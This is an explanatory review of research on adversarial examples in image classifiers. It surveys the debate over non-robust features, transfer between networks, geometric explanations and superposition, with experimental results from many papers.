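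*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* presents a newer defence that does not train on attacked images. Its network starts each run from a random state, so the researchers tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Progress is much smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

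### Can adversarial images fool people?

Bartoldson and colleagues describe several earlier experiments in which images made to fool networks also misled people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made the images with ordinary networks, and people made mistakes only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) attacked robust networks with small changes in the L2 norm. Their images fooled people more easily, and extra time did not always help. This fits the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that robust networks rely on features closer to the ones people notice, so an attack on such a network has to change something that people can also see.

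Small, deliberate changes can therefore affect human perception, but these experiments don't establish that people are as easy to fool as networks. Attacks can make an ordinary network misclassify almost every image, while people with enough time still recognise the objects. However, researchers can't calculate the gradient of a person's answer with respect to each pixel, so they have to borrow changes that work on networks. A search aimed directly at human vision might find more effective ones.

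### Where multimodal models stand

Training on far more varied images and text has not removed the sensitivity either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a caption, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also adjusted random noise to raise CLIP's score. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 with the caption "an image of a cat", but the adjusted noise reached 0.6 for similar captions, and even for a meaningless string of letters. They found that even the most robust image classifiers confidently classify huge numbers of images that people would not assign to any class.

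The most direct evidence on current commercial models comes from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, who found that subtle image changes made with public models also mislead commercial ones. Outsiders usually can't calculate gradients through a commercial model, so they have to test it with images designed to fool other networks. These tests can reveal a weakness, but they can't measure a robust accuracy comparable with the figures for CIFAR-10.

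Ordinary inconsistency is a different problem. A model may answer a question correctly once, then get it wrong when someone repeats or slightly rewords it. Nobody has searched for a change that would make the model fail, so these errors show how reliable it is in normal use, not how it would perform under attack.

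## Do the perturbations exploit real patterns in the data?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore patterns that a small change can reverse, but it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that those patterns help to predict the label, which would explain the loss of accuracy. On this account, photographs contain faint patterns that are typical of a class but that people don't notice. Ordinary training picks them up because they improve accuracy, and an attack replaces them with the patterns of another class.

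### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

so it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

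E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can push its usefulness below zero, so that it points to the wrong class. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the scaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, and an attack with a budget of 0.06 turns this into −0.95. The same attack lowers the usefulness of the one strong feature only from 0.90 to 0.84.

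Ilyas gave Communications of the ACM the example of a floppy ear as a robust feature, because it still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels. Such changes can easily hide or replace a very faint pattern that also predicts the class. The ordinary loss depends only on how well features predict the label, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

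To test whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could predict the label:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to change the image until the network gives that class as its answer. The budget is 0.5 in the L2 norm, or about 2/255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly.
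3. Label the changed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a photograph of a cat might have the label "deer". The researchers chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet animals into nine classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary test images.

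| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Networks trained on random labels get about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images right. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should have done no better than that, because it would have learned patterns that don't help classify real photographs.

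One objection is that the new network merely copied the old one. Eric Wallace, who took part in a published discussion of the paper, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment works across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It may well be copying features, but they would raise accuracy on real photographs only if they were useful there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

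### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

When the targets are random, robust features can contribute to the result. Suppose that a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move it by at most 0.1. Before the attack, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero and doesn't predict the label. The attack then moves the feature towards each image's label. It rises to 1.1 for cats labelled "cat" and to −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat", so the average for that label is now 0.1. For the label "dog" it is −0.1. A network could learn to distinguish cats from dogs using this small difference, even though the feature is robust.

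With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the feature's value is about −0.9 for all of them. A network that relies on this feature will learn the reverse association and misclassify real photographs. Robust features can therefore only lower the score, so the 43.7% must come from something else.

Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) measured the leak on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features, taken from another linear classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on the random-target data, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target data, which is worse than guessing. More complicated robust features might leak more, so 23.5% is a lower bound. The 63.3% accuracy for random targets is therefore higher than non-robust features alone would give.

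Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the fixed-target network followed the visible content of an image, for example by labelling a cat as a deer. It did so on 16.2% of the test images and gave the correct answer on 43.7%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the network trained on the resulting images followed the visible content 65.5% of the time and was right on only 5.8% of the test images. This is presumably because small changes that follow a robust network's gradient alter few of the patterns that ordinary networks use.

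### Images rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features cause the sensitivity, removing them from the training data should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the outputs of the layer just before its final scores. For each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and changed it step by step to

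minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

They then gave the rebuilt image x′ the label of x. It matches x in the features the robust network uses, but its other features come mostly from the random starting image and so are unrelated to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the training set in the same way with an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set without any attacks and tested them on the usual CIFAR-10 test images.

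| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The same training procedure produced a fairly robust network from one dataset and a fragile one from another. The sensitivity therefore can't be due to the architecture or to gradient descent alone.

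Later tests weakened this result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 in a similar way and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack. In one case, robust accuracy in the L∞ norm was 12.4% at a budget of 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Rebuilding the data can thus give a network some resistance to very small changes, but it is no substitute for adversarial training.

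### Adversarial examples without features

An attack does not have to use features that help with real photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed one that avoids them. He trained ten further networks for the same task and looked for a change that would

minimise loss(attacked network, target class) + average loss(other networks, true class)

A change that makes a cat look more like a deer to every network would raise the second term, so the search favours changes that affect only the attacked network. Nakkiran tested whether the examples fooled a freshly trained network, then repeated the fixed-target experiment using these examples. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network trained on the examples, measured against the true labels and against the labels that its training data paired with the same visible content.

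| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. In his results for the standard L∞ attack, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. This qualifies the original experiment by showing that networks don't always rely on non-robust features when these conflict with the visible content.

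Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such examples, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the sensitivity came from fitting the wrong labels.

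He also objects that the definition of non-robust features is too broad. For example, one could add the strength of a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs to a robust feature, such as floppy ears. On real photographs the combined feature is as useful as the ears alone, but it counts as non-robust because an attacker can reverse it by adding the pattern. Every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation for their results. In that experiment, an attack would add the pattern and leave the ears in place, so the new network would learn to associate the ears with the wrong class.

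Engstrom and colleagues reply that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing accidental faults in networks will not be enough to make the networks robust. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, or that the dataset alone causes them.

### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to tell the two kinds apart. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged their predictions. Then they measured how far a perturbation moved this average, using a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

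score = distance(original, perturbed) / typical distance between real images of the two classes

A score near 1 means the other networks also assign the changed image to a different class. A score near 0 means the change has little effect on networks other than the one attacked, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of successful examples that scored below 0.1. It was 64% at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 37% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. So at the usual budget of 8/255, a standard attack on an ordinary network almost always changes something that other networks also respond to. But the figures cover only the examples this attack finds, and Nakkiran's method found bugs at 8/255 for nearly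 every image.

The score measures agreement between networks, but networks might agree because they share faults unrelated to real patterns. To check the score, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment. With standard attacks and random targets, accuracy on the ordinary test set was 62.0%, close to the original 63.3%. With fixed targets it was 33.4%, about ten points below the original 43.7% but still far above guessing. With examples designed to have low scores, accuracy was only 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed targets, which suggests that networks learn nothing useful from examples that don't affect other networks.

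Bugs are also fragile. Random crops, rotations and similar changes restored the correct answer for 86% of the examples designed to affect only one network, but only 4.5% of standard ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. The average input change needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at 0.013 in the L∞ norm with this method, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

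The original claim holds in a narrower form. Many adversarial examples arise from quirks of one network, and better training can remove some of them. But the standard attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit patterns that help to classify new images.

### What kind of patterns are they?

Non-robust features could be oddities of a dataset, such as traces left by a camera, or small parts of things that people also recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are small parts of recognisable things. The texture of a dog's nose, for instance, is part of the dog's overall shape, but is much easier to change than the whole shape.

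They trained networks on fixed-target data, where robust features point to the wrong class, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than guessing. On nine classes of ImageNet animals, it was 22% to 24%, about twice what guessing gives. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it was only 11% to 14%, so the evidence there is weak.

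This overlap could explain why rebuilt datasets give so little robustness. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 on a network trained on such data had high scores, so bugs were not the main problem. They suggest that images rebuilt from robust features still contain the small, fragile parts of those features, and that networks relearn them during ordinary training.

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should count as real features. They trained networks on rebuilt images without labels, using methods such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise. Then they trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are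 shortcuts specific to supervised learning.

However, the test puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. A method that never sees the labels has little reason to pick out a faint pattern instead of that content. The result is good evidence that non-robust features carry little information about an image as a whole, but they can still predict its label.

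### Why adversarial examples transfer

The same account explains why an image made to fool one network often fools another. If both networks learned similar non-robust features from similar data, replacing those features will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't fool other networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images.

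Networks share only some of these features. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Springer and colleagues suggest that a dog has many small parts that predict "dog" equally well, and that different networks may rely on different ones. Networks have less choice among larger, more robust patterns, so they are more likely to share them. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, examples made with a slightly robust network fooled ordinary networks more often than examples made with an ordinary one, especially when they were designed to produce a particular wrong answer.

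Two later papers also found that adversarial examples transfer better when they come from robust networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks mislead many other kinds of model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds weak transfer between ordinary classifiers under a simple attack, but stronger transfer between adversarially trained ones. If non-robust features were the main thing networks had in common, the examples should have transferred better between the ordinary classifiers.

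### What the data and the loss asked for

A network that uses non-robust features has done what its training rewarded. Its designers wanted it to recognise a frog by the features a person would use, but they gave it only images, labels and a loss that falls whenever a prediction improves. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because they arise from a mismatch between what people consider a small change and the differences that matter for predicting the label.

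They work out this mismatch for two normally distributed classes with opposite means. The most accurate classifier weights each input value by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one value has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The weights are 4 and 250, and the classifier makes almost no mistakes. Yet an attack that changes the input by at most 0.12 in the L2 norm makes it wrong 57% of the time. That change is tiny by this measure, but it is six standard deviations of the second value.

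In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights become 2.3 and 0.9. The same attack then causes errors on only 3.4% of inputs, but the error without an attack rises to 1.9%, because the classifier now makes little use of its best evidence.

The relabelling experiment also implies a security risk. Nakkiran points out that an attacker who can invisibly alter every training image could leave all the labels correct and still make the network learn the wrong ones. By symmetry with the fixed-target result, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way would give the attacker's chosen wrong class 43.7% of the time.

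Non-robust features are useful only as long as new images resemble the training data. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides with nine classes, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They used random targets, so leakage may explain some of this accuracy. Ordinary training on the original slides gave 89% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 76%. Blurring, added noise and similar damage to the test images reduced accuracy to 25% for ordinary training and 46% for adversarial training.

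Fragile patterns may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 4% to 5% of ImageNet's validation images were misclassified by an ordinary network but not by a robust one of the same design. Removing the finest detail from these images corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 32% of them. Any small change would probably have corrected some, because the researchers had selected images that the network got wrong. Cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of this group but brought nearly as many others into it.

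## Does the sensitivity come from geometry or from how networks store features?

Fragile patterns in photographs account for much of what a standard attack changes, but they don't explain why so small a change is enough to alter a network's answer. The reason may be geometric, since almost every point in a space with thousands of dimensions may lie close to a boundary between classes. It may also be how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has units, so small changes to many features can add up to a large error in a single feature. The geometric theorems rest on assumptions that photographs don't meet, and the best evidence for the storage explanation comes from small artificial networks.

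### Why most of a high-dimensional space lies near a boundary

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the volume lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so all possible images form a 3,072-dimensional cube. Dividing the images by average brightness cuts this cube into a darker half and a brighter half. Two random points in the cube are typically an L2 distance of 22.6 apart, but a random point's signed distance from the cut has a standard deviation of only 0.29, because its bright and dark values mostly cancel. About 99% of the cube therefore lies in the darker half or within 0.67 of it.

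Something similar holds for sets of any shape. If a set fills at least half of the cube, at most e^(−πε²) of the volume lies further than ε from it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies this to classifiers. The region that a classifier assigns to one class usually fills less than half of the cube, so the other regions together fill more than half, and almost every point is close to them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restate the resulting theorem. With at least this probability, the classifier either already gets a random image of the class wrong or changes its answer after some change of length ε or less:

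1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class's images, compared with an even spread over the cube. For an evenly spread class, U is 1. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 1.74 in the L2 norm, and for such a class the theorem would then leave at most about 7 images in a million both correctly classified and safe from those changes. The theorem covers every possible classifier, so no training method could do better.

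### Photographs do not fill the cube

The guarantee disappears once U reaches about 146,000, which takes very little confinement in 3,072 dimensions. A class that used only 99.6% of the range of each value would have a density over 200,000. It would still be vulnerable, because the same argument works in a slightly smaller cube. But photographs are far more confined, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and random noise almost never looks like a frog.

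*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has almost all of its probability in a very small volume. To test whether real images meet this condition, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box, aligned with the principal components, around each class in three image collections. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, which makes the theorem's bound meaningless. They produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals, but the seed collection has only 300 originals per class. Its boxes therefore probably understate the true volume, though the measured volume is far smaller than the condition requires.

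A class with small volume is safe only if it also lies far enough from the other classes. Human vision suggests that classes of photographs do. The theorem would apply to people as well as networks, so if photographs met its assumptions, people would misclassify nearly all of them after some barely visible change. Experiments with people so far suggest nothing so extreme.

Measurements on real datasets also count against concentration as the main cause. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the minimum vulnerability that concentration would impose on any classifier for datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robust networks were far more vulnerable than this minimum. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a more accurate method and ruled out concentration of the images as the reason researchers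 had not found robust models. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic minimum must also account for the labels.

The number of pixels still matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks on each size. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the food pictures it had classified correctly took a typical change per value of 4.5/255 at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.9/255 at 400 by 400. The total L2 length of the change rose from 2.0 to 5.2, but it was spread over 39 times as many values. Attacks became harder to see at higher resolution in all three image collections tested.

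Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, by contrast, needed the same change per pixel at both sizes. Enlarging a digit adds no detail, whereas a sharper photograph contains fine patterns that a network can learn to use. The effect of resolution may therefore come from the data rather than the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

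### Networks with random weights

Another geometric argument concerns the network instead of the images. Consider a linear function w·x with random weights. Its sign changes at a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖ from x. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to x, so this distance is typically about

‖x‖/√d

For a CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5, the norm ‖x‖ is about 28 and the distance to the boundary is about 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters each value by just over 2/255. An equally bright image with more pixels is the same distance from the boundary, so the change per value is smaller.

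Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that random ReLU networks behave in much the same way if the number of layers is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. They scale the input so that its norm is √d, and then show that:

1. The network's output at x is no larger than a constant.
2. The length of its gradient at x is at least a constant.
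3. The gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x.

The output therefore changes at a nearly steady rate along the gradient, so a step of constant length is enough to reverse its sign. That step is tiny compared with the input's norm of √d. The constants grow with depth, and the result fails for extremely deep random networks, whose output is almost the same for every input.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same few weights across the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that ones with random weights also have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance and without a method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) reduced the distance to a constant times ‖x‖/√d and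 proved that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example with at least 95% probability.

The main difficulty was bounding how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so Daniely and Mehalel could split the layer into small blocks and bound each one. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth non-linear function. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, though they expect a similar proof to work for it.

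So a network can be sensitive to tiny changes before it has learned anything. But a random network doesn't classify images correctly to begin with, and training can move the boundaries away from the images or closer to them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues measured suggest that they partly do. However, adversarial training can make the same architectures much more robust, so the sensitivity isn't an unavoidable result of the architecture.

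### Changes that leave the set of photographs

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. They form something like a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in the cube. Training includes no examples off this sheet, so a network may behave badly there.

Suppose a linear regression is trained to score photographs as +1 or −1, and its random starting weights have a part of length 2 perpendicular to every training input. Gradient descent leaves this part unchanged. If new photographs lie on the same sheet as the training inputs, this part doesn't affect their scores, and test error can be zero. But changing a photograph by a length of 0.5 in this part's direction raises its score by 1, which turns a score of −1 into 0.

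This can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. The explanation also doesn't fit the fixed-target experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trained on the altered images learned to classify real photographs.

### How much of image space does each class take up?

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, based on the shape of the region that a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all images, natural or not, that it classifies as a cat with a probability above 0.9. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then calculate an effective number of dimensions from the variances along the samples' principal components, using the same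 formula that gave the effective number of weak directions in linear regression.

| Network | Dimensions of the input | Natural images of one class | Images the network assigns to one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-sized images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

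(For CLIP, the last column counts images whose match with a caption exceeds a high threshold.)

Another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the Wide ResNet's region. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every photograph lies close to every class.

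They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their regions were also further from random noise. Most samples still looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable, including a deer from a region with about 80 dimensions.

The sampling method alone could produce this correlation, so the correlation does not establish that high dimension causes the sensitivity. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny step, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their measured dimension is close to 3,072. For a robust network, the search has to move much further, and the samples become more alike, which lowers their measured dimension. Sensitivity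 would then cause the high measured dimension.

Another limitation is that the measure captures how evenly the samples spread, not dimension in the strict sense. For any ordinary network, robust or not, the region has all 3,072 dimensions, because if an image gets a probability above 0.9, so does every image close enough to it. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% although its regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 effective dimensions, so a network can resist many attacks even when its regions have many effective dimensions.

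To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with an ellipsoid in d of the D dimensions. Its squared distance from a random point is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. As d rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance in their simulation falls from about 500 to about 50, or from a distance of 22 to one of 7. But the usual budget allows at most 1.74, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times too far away. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives 3.3, which is still too far.) The regions of real non-robust networks come much closer to ordinary images than this. Their exact shape and position must therefore matter, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine either.

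### Superposition and interference

The storage account assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more features than that, so some directions overlap. When the network reads one feature, it then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference.

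Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of them overlap by −1/2. If the features have the strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network reads the first one as

max(a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2, 0)

and reads the others in the same way. Suppose that only the first feature is present, with a strength of 0.3. The readings are 0.3, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If an attacker raises the other two features to 0.3 as well, all three readings become zero. The first feature hasn't changed, but the network can no longer detect it.

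Networks may store features this way despite the risk because most features are rarely present at the same time. Shi and colleagues also consider two features that share a single unit, one with a positive sign and the other negative. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, the network makes a mistake only when both are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. The total squared error is one-fiftieth of what it would be if the unit stored one feature and ignored the other.

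As the number of features grows, an attacker can exploit interference from more of them. With 100 features spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.2. If an attacker changes the 99 other features by 0.01 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, the reading of the remaining feature shifts by about 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same adding-up effect for linear classifiers, where the weights have the role that the overlaps have here.

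### Experiments with small networks

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks of this size, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to reproduce their input. They varied how often each feature was present, because networks superpose more features when features are rare. An attack could change the input by 10% of its average norm. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the test. However, vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

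Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis think this should have weakened the trend rather than created it. They also ran the reverse experiment, training networks on attacked inputs. These networks had less superposition than normally trained ones on the same kind of data, and in the pair they examined most closely, the network trained on attacked inputs had half the average interference. But the robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well.

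Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust training makes the network give up fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. The experiment used the same kind of network, but with 30 features multiplied by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

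The data made this outcome almost inevitable. An attack's size depended on the norm of the whole input, and nearly all of that norm came from the strong features. At the highest sparsity, an attack could change a weak feature by about five times its full value, and ignoring a weak feature added little to the error. The experiment shows how the accounts based on non-robust features and on superposition could both be right, but real networks may not have features that divide so neatly.

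Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first published in October 2025, built a task in which they could check the right answer after every attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network must squeeze this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. To move the answer from class j to class k, the best change is proportional to

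Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W holds the weights into the narrow layer and each w is the direction from which the network reads a class. This change alters the evidence for unrelated classes too, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with the difference between w_k and w_j. Attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). That is weak evidence for superposition, however, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and an attack that follows the gradient would match it with or without interference.

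Stronger evidence comes from a control in which the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes. The class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

The same task suggests one reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the overlaps stay the same.

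### Does the same happen in image classifiers?

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Nobody can list all the features of a ResNet, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's outputs from a few active units in a large set. They hope that each unit corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, using the same number of active units. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But they could not change the amount of superposition directly, so they tested only whether robust training affects it, using the autoencoder's error as a proxy. Shi and colleagues note that other differences between the networks could also affect this error.

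Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's units. In the last layer tested, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, as expected if an attack adds many small interfering features. However, the autoencoder might also need more units because the attacked images produce outputs unlike any it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a result that conflicts with the simple version of the account. They measured each autoencoder unit's share pᵢ of the total activity and calculated an effective number of features:

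F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active units give an F of 4, but shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Adversarial training lowered F when the task was hard or the network was small, as the superposition account predicts. When the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, it raised F and made the network more robust. F depends on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, so both this result and the one for ResNet-18 are indirect measurements.

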